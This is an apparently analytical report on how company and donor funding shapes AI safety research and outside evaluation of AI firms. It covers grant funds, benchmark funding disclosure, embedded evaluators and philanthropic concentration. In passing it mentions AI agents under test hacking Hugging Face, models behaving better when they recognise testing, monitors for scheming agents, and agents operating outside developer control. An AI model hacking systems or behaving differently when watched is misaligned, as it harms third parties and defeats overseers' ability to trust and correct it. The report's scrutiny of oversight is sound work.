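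Gnewuch and Ruas also found that industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding. This gap could mean that company money increases a paper's influence. It could also arise because companies fund researchers who were already successful, or produce widely needed tools. Some researchers, for example, cite the paper that introduced PyTorch, Meta's machine-learning software, simply because they use the software.

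The type of funding accounts for about 1.8% of the variation in citations, not 13.3% as the study says. The correlation is 0.133, and the share of variation is the square of that. The study also describes industry-funded research as increasingly insular because it cites other industry-funded papers 2% more than average, but by the same measure, papers with other funding or none cited their own kind even more.

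### What AI companies study and neglect

The best evidence on topics in AI safety comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these papers, 1,178 were on safety and reliability, with 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

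The companies focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities gave much more attention to ethics and bias, such as unjustified differences in how a model treats people of different races or incomes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for topics that matter once a model is in use. Papers on these topics made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The rates below are their counts divided by each group's total number of generative AI papers. A paper with half its authors at a company counts as half a company paper.

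| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 | 38% |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 | 18% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 7.8 | 15.7 | 55% |
| Effects on behavior, including persuasion | 4.5 | 3.9 | 38% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 4.2 | 4.6 | 85% |

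Companies published much less than universities on medicine and misinformation, but twice as much on accuracy. That fits Trout's prediction that companies would work hard on fabricated answers. Both groups published very little on persuasion and other effects on behavior, and at similar rates. Companies had six such papers and universities had 16, none of which covered addiction or the relationships users form with chatbots.

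The overall gap between 4% and 6% is weak evidence that companies neglect safety. Both figures are shares of all generative AI research, and many of the papers counted have little to do with safety. For example, a paper on using a language model to predict share prices would count under finance. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% compared with 12%. Universities also have medical schools and social scientists, which could explain some of the difference in subjects. The study covers only published research, so a company that studied persuasion privately would appear to have ignored it.

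In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 sources published later, mostly by outsiders. The scores covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, and ran from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for an evaluation described in enough detail to interpret. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

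That comparison exaggerates the difference, because outside studies were included for having evaluated one of the seven subjects, while developers could score zero for leaving a subject out. Profit doesn't fully explain the difference either. When Reuel and colleagues compared developers' release reports, non-profit organisations averaged 0.56, the same as companies, and universities averaged only 0.77. Developers of all kinds tend to report little about their own models' social effects.

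Interviews with ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers give better evidence of commercial motives. One described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies don't report environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad. Environmental reporting had also fallen sharply since 2023, although developers had already shown they could do it. These accounts support the claim that commercial interests influence what companies report. Neither Strauss's nor Reuel's team tested whether company grants influence what university researchers study, because both sorted research by who produced it, not by who funded it.

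### Whether company money changes conclusions about AI safety

The effect that Cochrane and Oostrom found in medicine may also exist in AI safety, but no published study appears to compare the conclusions of company-funded and independent papers in that field.

The closest study looked at how authors describe the weaknesses of their own work. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the limitations sections of 16,067 papers on language processing. Authors acknowledged limited scope, such as testing only small models or only English, in 56.6% of papers written entirely by employees of large companies and 63.6% of papers with no authors from large companies. The team, which included Google researchers, found no other statistically significant difference between the two groups.

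Company authors may be less candid about the limits of their work, or they may have fewer limits to admit because they have the computing power to test more and larger models. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn that their data capture what authors say about their papers, not what is true of them. A paper that lists every limitation can still reach a biased conclusion.

A better test would follow Oostrom and compare papers that ask the same question about the same model, such as whether a safeguard stops it from helping with a cyberattack. Even then, a difference wouldn't prove bias. Company staff might reach a more favorable conclusion because internal data that outsiders can't see supports it. Companies might also hire better researchers. Industrial selection, through hiring or grants, could also produce the difference without changing any researcher's mind. In *Studying People to Study AI*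 (2026), some of the experts interviewed doubted the rigor and neutrality of industry research. But one also thought that people in AI safety were probably prejudiced against academia, because they believe a lot of the good research has come from elsewhere.

There may also be too few papers for the test. Suppose half of independent papers conclude that a safeguard works, and company funding raises that share by as much as Cochrane found for drugs, to about 64%. A study would need roughly 200 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Strauss and colleagues found only 383 company papers across all of safety and reliability in more than five years, and few of them addressed the same question.

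Oostrom's results suggest looking first at unpublished work. If AI companies registered their safety evaluations before running them, outsiders could at least count how many were never published, even if they disagreed about which published conclusions were too favorable.

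## Company grants, contracts and model access for outsiders

AI companies also fund safety research by outsiders. They give grants and computing credits, contribute to funds that other organisations run, and hire outside evaluators. A university researcher can publish findings that a company's own staff might have to keep confidential, but the company may still have chosen the topic, and it can often cut off access to the model before the study is finished.

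### Credits and model access

In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to the company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the grants come as credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models (training them further on new data).

In-kind support is model access, computing credits or data given instead of money. Credits usually cost a company less than their face value. For example, Thinking Machines might spend $20,000 to supply computing that it normally sells for $50,000. Researchers can't use the credits to pay a student or rent another company's chips, so credits mostly help people who already have a salary from somewhere else.

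Thinking Machines suggested topics but said it would consider others. Several of the suggested topics assume that companies will keep releasing open-weight models, as Thinking Machines had just done. One is how to build safeguards that survive when a user modifies the model. But the company also invited research on the most harm a model could do after a determined attacker had modified it, and said a proof that lasting safeguards are impossible would be useful. Such findings could become arguments against releasing open-weight models at all.

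Thinking Machines could stop a researcher's credits, but it couldn't take back a model the researcher had already downloaded. With a closed model, the company can withdraw access at any point in the study. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, that evaluators may soften or avoid critical findings because they need the company's cooperation to see its next model. This could happen without any threat from the company, since an evaluator with ten staff and access to three companies' models would know that losing one would limit the work it could do.

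### Funds that several organisations pay into

A company can give up some of its influence by paying into a fund that someone else manages. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with money from four AI companies and several philanthropic donors, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The same four companies founded the Forum, an industry body. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, described in its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a third fund in June, for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact.

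| Fund | Total | Companies that contribute | Who runs it | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum | Two rounds, the second with 11 grants worth over $5 million |
| The Alignment Project | £27 million | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | UK AISI | 60 in the first round |
| Multi-agent safety call | Up to $10 million | Google DeepMind, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm | Schmidt Sciences manages the call, and the funders consider applications jointly | Decisions due in autumn 2026 |

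According to an older version of the Frontier Model Forum's page, Meridian Prime administered the AI Safety Fund independently. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, which ran the fund, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The companies' industry body therefore now manages the money they gave for independent research. Nobody seems to have set out to weaken the fund's independence, but the firewall (an arrangement under which funders have no say over projects, methods or publication) depended on an organisation that could close.

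The fund has also been slow. Applications for its second round closed in January 2025, but the winners were not public until Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* appeared that December. The Forum chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, at least six concern biological threats or cyberattacks, and none concerns persuasion, bias or users' mental health. The fund's stated purpose of reducing risks to public safety and security gave its managers a good reason to choose such topics, though one would also expect company money to favor them. The managers also paid Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, to build monitors that detect when an AI agent is scheming, so at least one grant addresses a fault in the model rather than misuse by its users.

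Some of the fund's output is a public good. The fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed to find out whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses (Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*). Regulators and rival companies can run the same test. The fund's main weakness is its size. Its $10 million is about 0.007% of what Anthropic alone had raised by the time it filed to go public. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address bottlenecks it considers urgent.

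The funders of the multi-agent call have more direct control over projects. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, three papers inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, the foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency. Reviewers judge proposals partly on how well they fit the resulting agenda. The funder that pays for a project may also add its own conditions if the researchers agree. Researchers normally keep the intellectual property, and the published rules don't give funders a right to block papers.

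Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funds multi-year projects through one-year gifts and doesn't promise the later ones. If a team hires a researcher with a two-year, $600,000 award, and the second gift depends on progress in the first year, the team has a reason to choose an experiment that will produce results quickly and to consider how the funder will receive them. Schmidt Sciences can pay several years in advance when a university's rules require it, so the yearly payments are a choice.

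The call also includes a sensible safeguard against crowding out. Reviewers ask whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. If they apply this test strictly, Google's money will go to work that Google and its rivals would otherwise neglect.

### How much influence 21% buys

OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about 21%. OpenAI joined after the project had launched with a little over £15 million, so it supplied nearly half of the £12 million that came later. The company states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence how the project selects proposals.

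The selection process makes it believable that OpenAI did not choose which projects its money supported. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. OpenAI says its contribution increased the number of already-vetted projects that the fund could support in that round. If so, the money went to the next proposals on a list that other people had drawn up. LawZero was among the winners. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, later urged safety-minded researchers to leave OpenAI and its competitors, so a company trying to buy goodwill would probably not have chosen it.

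A minority funder can still shape a field by choosing which fund to support. Suppose there are two funds with £21.4 million each, one for research on alignment and one for research on how chatbots affect their users. If a company gives £5.6 million to the alignment fund, that fund grows to £27 million and its share of the combined money rises from 50% to 56%, although neither fund's reviewers have changed their standards. If four companies each gave that amount, the share would rise to 67%. This is industrial selection at the level of funds, and a rule that keeps funders out of project selection does not prevent it.

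In explaining what outside research it wants to support, OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that independent researchers should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans. The Alignment Project's topics include complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. Economic theory supports this division of labour, because private companies tend to underfund basic research most. But theoretical work is unlikely to embarrass OpenAI. If outsiders do the theory while companies test the products, most of the independent money goes to work where a conflict of interest would do the least damage.

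Fund managers may also worry about whether a funder will contribute again. If OpenAI didn't contribute to a second round of the same size, and nobody replaced it, the project would lose the money for about 12 of 60 average-sized grants. UK AISI also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it can't legally require the company to submit models for testing. There is no sign that either concern affected the first round. OpenAI's grant would create less pressure if the company had promised to contribute for several years, whatever the researchers found.

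Knowing how much each company gave would also make it easier to judge their influence. UK AISI's announcement gives the amount for OpenAI but not for Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon Web Services, so the four together could account for much more than 21%.

### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

Outsiders can't allow for a conflict of interest they don't know about. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch only then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

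Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted the following month that Epoch should have been more transparent. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch used a different version of the model and of the problem set than OpenAI had, and OpenAI may have let o3 use more computing power, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating.

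FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, but a company could fund a safety benchmark on the same terms. Suppose it paid for a test of whether models give dangerous advice, held most of the questions and answers, and then announced the best score in the industry. The result might be honest, but a customer who learned about the funding afterwards could not check whether the model had seen the questions.

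This would be easy to prevent. A contract can let the researchers name their funder from the first day. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on an evaluator's questions without permission. They also suggest planting distinctive "canary" data among the questions, so that evaluators can later check whether a model was trained on them.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

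The Youth AI Safety Institute named its company funders when it launched on 5 May 2026, but critics still doubted its independence. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, games and technology for parents. The institute will test AI products that children use, publish the results and set safety standards. Common Sense Media (2026) lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders, along with several financiers and the Walton Family Foundation. The institute acknowledges on its website that some funders make products it tests.

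The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) hoped the project would succeed but was sceptical of "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". He was responding to an announcement by Geoffrey Fowler, a former *Washington Post* columnist who had just joined the institute. Fowler had already addressed the objection in *What is AI doing to our kids?*, where he wrote that the funders have no say over what the institute publishes and that he had criticised Amazon while working for a newspaper owned by Jeff Bezos.

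Bruce Reed, the head of AI at Common Sense Media, told Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* that companies have no say in the tests, the results or what gets published. He said the money comes from a mix of sources and that companies regularly yell at Common Sense Media about their ratings. He would be glad to see the government do this work, but he thinks that it is hard for government to do and that the current administration isn't interested.

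The organisation's existing ratings give Reed some support. Hendrix notes that it has rated one funder's product, ChatGPT-5, "high risk", the same as the Gemini product for schools from Google, which isn't a listed funder. It rated Claude, another funder's product, "moderate risk". Three ratings of different products aren't enough to show whether money made a difference, and the organisation may have issued them when it had less to lose. The institute now has a budget of $20 million a year, but the launch announcement doesn't give each funder's share, so parents can't tell whether losing Anthropic would cut that budget by 2% or 40%.

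Outsiders will be able to check some of the institute's work, because it plans to release open-source tests that developers can run on their own models. If independent researchers ran the same tests on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and got very different results from the published ratings, they would have a reason to suspect favoritism. The institute will also need some private tests, because a company could train its model to pass a public one. Unlike many other evaluators, it can test most of the products it covers with an ordinary consumer account. But Fowler writes that it eventually wants to test frontier models before release, which would require the companies' permission.

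In November 2026 OpenAI accepted more specific terms for another project on children, committing $2 million to an international network of scientists who study how AI affects children (OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*). The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Publishing every result would prevent the selective publication that Oostrom found in drug trials, but only if someone keeps a list of the studies the teams begin.

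### Evaluators who depend on the companies they evaluate

A company that hires an evaluator to judge it can hire someone else next year if the evaluator is too harsh. The simplest safeguard is to pay the same fee whatever the result, but Brundage and colleagues don't think this is enough, because the evaluator may still expect a favorable report to bring more work or better access. They point to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when competition for clients helped reduce some audits to a formality.

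They therefore recommend further rules. The person who leads an audit should own no shares in the company. Other team members may own some if they disclose it, since a complete ban would exclude many of the few people with the right expertise. Audit firms should keep their audits separate from any consulting, and people should have to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Contracts should follow standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most lenient auditor.

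Some of these rules also appear in AEF-1, the first standard for frontier AI evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and several other evaluators set up in December 2025. Under AEF-1, payment can't depend on the results, evaluators must be free to choose their methods, and they must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. A disclosure rule like this would have revealed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath much earlier. But companies don't have to hire evaluators who follow the standard, and an evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one client still depends on that client after disclosing it.

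Limiting the share of income an auditor earns from one client would directly reduce its financial dependence on that client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often become concerned about dependence when one client provides 10% or 15% of annual fees. Such a limit is difficult to meet in frontier AI because there are so few clients. An evaluator that worked equally for the five or so American frontier developers and for nobody else would get 20% of its income from each. To bring each down to 10%, it would have to earn half of its income elsewhere. That favors large consulting firms over small specialists, even though the specialists may understand the models better.

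Anthropic's contract with Accenture, a consulting firm, shows what a revenue limit can miss. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, well below a 10% limit.

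But Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so a report that made those businesses afraid of Claude could damage its sales. The field is also small: Faculty was one of the 11 winners in the second round of the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic helped pay for. Readers should want to see Accenture's methods and evidence before relying on its conclusions, though none of this proves that it will go easy on Anthropic.

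Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or the government, and that it is paying directly because neither option exists yet. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one such pool, an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into. Brundage and colleagues also list insurers, industry levies and large customers as possible sources of funding, but they don't recommend any, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the auditing industry growing, though less obviously in who pays for it.

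### Working inside the company without its money

METR, which doesn't accept payment for evaluations, began working inside Anthropic under a different arrangement in October. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff (Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

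Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for this much access. Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo argues that these tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and it may behave better when it recognises it is being tested. Apollo is preparing to offer embedded evaluation itself, so it would benefit if companies agreed. Still, an evaluator who sees only the final model can't report on what happened in the months before.

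Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may tell readers whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

METR's reports show why the right to describe redactions is worth having. Early in 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it could assure readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. It couldn't say the same of its November report on Anthropic, which was heavily redacted, so it disclosed the redactions at the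 top and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the reasoning, but they know to trust it less than they otherwise might. If METR had not been allowed to describe the redactions, the two reports would have looked equally well supported.

Anthropic could still end the arrangement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a blog post, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can send its evaluators home after a critical report. If it did, METR could tell the public, and Anthropic would have to explain itself to investors and customers. This gives METR some protection against sudden expulsion, but less against a gradual loss of cooperation,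 such as staff taking longer to answer questions.

Gyges also objects to METR's social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Anthropic's criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but that part of the criteria doesn't mention friendships. Friendships are harder to forbid because the field has only a few hundred full-time evaluators, many of whom trained or worked with the people they now evaluate.

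Taking no fees gives METR one advantage over Accenture. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose its access and the free use of Anthropic's models, but it could still pay its staff. METR relies on donations, so its independence also depends on its donors, and donors who support AI safety can have their own ties to AI companies.

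## Philanthropic money and its ties to AI companies

METR can turn down companies' fees because donors pay its staff. Donors fund much of the AI safety research done outside companies, and most of their money comes through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Donors don't need to sell AI products, but several of the largest have invested in Anthropic. People who grew rich at AI companies may also soon have far more to give than today's donors.

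### What donors pay for

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks donors should pay for safety work because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Donors can meanwhile train experts whom regulators might later hire. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how to detect AI systems that escape human control. They similarly concluded that steady funding from outside the industry would do more for independent monitoring than any other structural change, and that donors could start paying for it now.

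*The case for independent AI safety funding*, an essay from around the time AI companies launched their own AI Safety Fund in 2023, argues that companies prefer safety methods that help them financially and research that suits their strengths, such as tests on large models. It says they neglect alignment theory and experiments on small models, and fund established researchers more readily than they train new ones. It adds that outsiders may feel freer to say that a company is acting irresponsibly. The essay, which appears to come from a small grantmaker called the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, was a pitch for donations. Part of it is out of date, since companies now contribute to the Alignment Project, which funds theory.

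Still, no company has given outside theorists anything like the $160 million that Coefficient gave Resolution in July 2026. Resolution works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments, partly by using AI to speed up the research. It will receive $108 million unconditionally and another $52 million depending on its hiring and need for computing power. It says it will either make progress towards more trustworthy alignment methods or find evidence of why alignment is hard. A frontier AI company has less reason to pay for evidence that alignment is hard, because such evidence would strengthen the case for slowing down.

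Coefficient confirmed a grant six weeks after the first conversation. The AI Safety Fund's second round took far longer, although an open competition is bound to be slower than a negotiation with one applicant.

Donors also pay for people to enter the field. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online platform for charitable grants, the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000, to people and projects in AI safety and biosecurity. Small grants occasionally lead to something much larger. In 2023, four people choosing grants through Manifund gave $143,000 to start the research group Timaeus, which later merged into Resolution. Manifund chose this success as an example for fundraising, so it is not a typical result.

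Criticism of AI companies is harder to fund without donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and his priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for frontier companies that start inspecting one another's security under independent supervision.

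Critics funded by philanthropy depend on what their donors will tolerate. In October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation to fund one researcher because of public statements it found objectionable. The organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds also refuses to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Few people would object to the rule on violence, but the word "inflame" leaves a lot to the donor's judgement.

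### One funder supplies most of the money

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $351 million in 2025. Manifund uses a broader count to compare it with other funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
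|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Eight smaller funders | $62 million | $238 million | Various |

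On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the total in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both percentages are rough because many entries are estimates, some grants appear twice where one funder gave money to another, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks generally, which may include some unrelated to AI.

Several funds also share the same donors, so the field depends on a few people more than it appears to. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn the other $34 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. A researcher who applied to Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons would be asking for Moskovitz's money three times. However, different people judge the applications. SFF used 12 part-time recommenders in 2026, so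 a project that Coefficient's staff disliked could still win support.

Grantees can overstate their independence in the same way. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, and says their diversity makes the organisation more resilient. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which copies Coefficient's grant record, shows a single award from Coefficient of $28.675 million over three years. That would be about 96% of FAR.AI's commitments if they came to $30 million, and 82% if they came to $35 million. FAR.AI would probably survive losing any one of its other four principal supporters, but would not easily survive losing Coefficient.

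A dominant funder can also cause industrial selection without having ties to a company. In September 2026 Coefficient invited people to found new AI safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and it automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A long-term study of whether users become dependent on chatbots would have trouble qualifying. Strauss and colleagues found hardly any research on such effects from companies or universities, so Coefficient's priorities leave some of the same gap. The OpenAI Foundation, however, lists AI's effects on young people among its priorities. Researchers studying that subject may find it easier to interest the OpenAI Foundation, which has the most obvious conflict of interest, than Coefficient, the largest independent funder.

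### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, to examine how the agents had behaved. By then, donors had been paying for Redwood's expertise for five years. Open Philanthropy recommended $9.42 million when Redwood was new, followed by $10.7 million over 18 months. Redwood received another $36 million in November 2025, and Coefficient has since announced a grant of more than $70 million over two years.

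Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". This claim is believable and is the strongest point in favor of donors here, because nobody could have trained such a team in the weeks after the breach. But the grants support Redwood's work in general, so it would be wrong to say that Coefficient paid $36 million for this investigation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which two METR employees and one Redwood employee under contract with METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. On METR's usual terms, they took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from their remit, and could redact any non-public information except the basic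 terms of the engagement.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for an invitation, though not for money. METR discloses that they worried about discouraging AI companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says their assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis. A larger grant to Redwood would have paid for more analysts, but it couldn't have widened the investigation's remit.

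### Donors who invested in Anthropic

Anthropic named some of its earliest investors when it announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The eight smaller funders in the table include the Center, now called Macroscopic, and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt and his wife fund.

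Investors in that round therefore fund Coefficient, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences, which together gave about 85% of the 2025 total. That share doesn't measure how much of the money came from Anthropic's success, because Moskovitz was already a billionaire from Facebook and Coefficient also distributes other people's donations. The announcement didn't list how much each investor put in, and it can't show who still holds shares.

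Outsiders can't tell how an investment affects a donor's choices. Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, pays for campaigns to restrict AI development, which could make the company less valuable. But perhaps he would support even tougher measures if he had never invested.

Open Philanthropy's family and staff ties to AI companies go back to at least 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The grant page disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Wikiwand's *Coefficient Giving*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists him as a board member of Coefficient, as Open Philanthropy is now called.

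Disclosure lets readers take such ties into account, but the ties can still influence a decision. Recusal, or staying out of decisions that involve a conflict of interest, would work well if Coefficient were considering a grant to Anthropic. It works less well for research grants, because a finding about how to monitor AI agents, or about whether alignment is hard, could affect Anthropic even if the grant never mentions the company. A director who stayed out of every decision that might matter to Anthropic could do very little on AI safety.

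Some of the people who choose grants also work at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was one of the four grantmakers who picked Timaeus. His expertise may well have helped him spot a promising group early. But if most expert grantmakers work at frontier AI companies, charitable money could go to the same kinds of research those companies already favor.

When Smith suggested that Coefficient was seen as the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger rejected the description and said Coefficient didn't have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith nevertheless calls it a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to become one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Coefficient already depends less on its founders than it used to. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's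 foundation accounted for more than $200 million of the over $1 billion for all causes in 2025.

The other main channel, the OpenAI Foundation, is much more closely tied to a company. Its wealth is largely OpenAI stock, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme that covers AI safety. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under that programme. By 1 November it had published neither a list of recipients nor a way to apply. Until it names the recipients, outsiders can't tell whether it pays for research that might embarrass OpenAI.

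### When AI shares pay for scrutiny of AI companies

Anthropic's stock market listing in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, roughly $75 billion, into a new public benefit fund. Many employees also want to give, but they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

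In the best-known forecast of the total, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounds up to about $40 billion. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), so the new money would add about 6%. The forecast is a projection rather than a set of pledges, and it assumes that OpenAI also lists.

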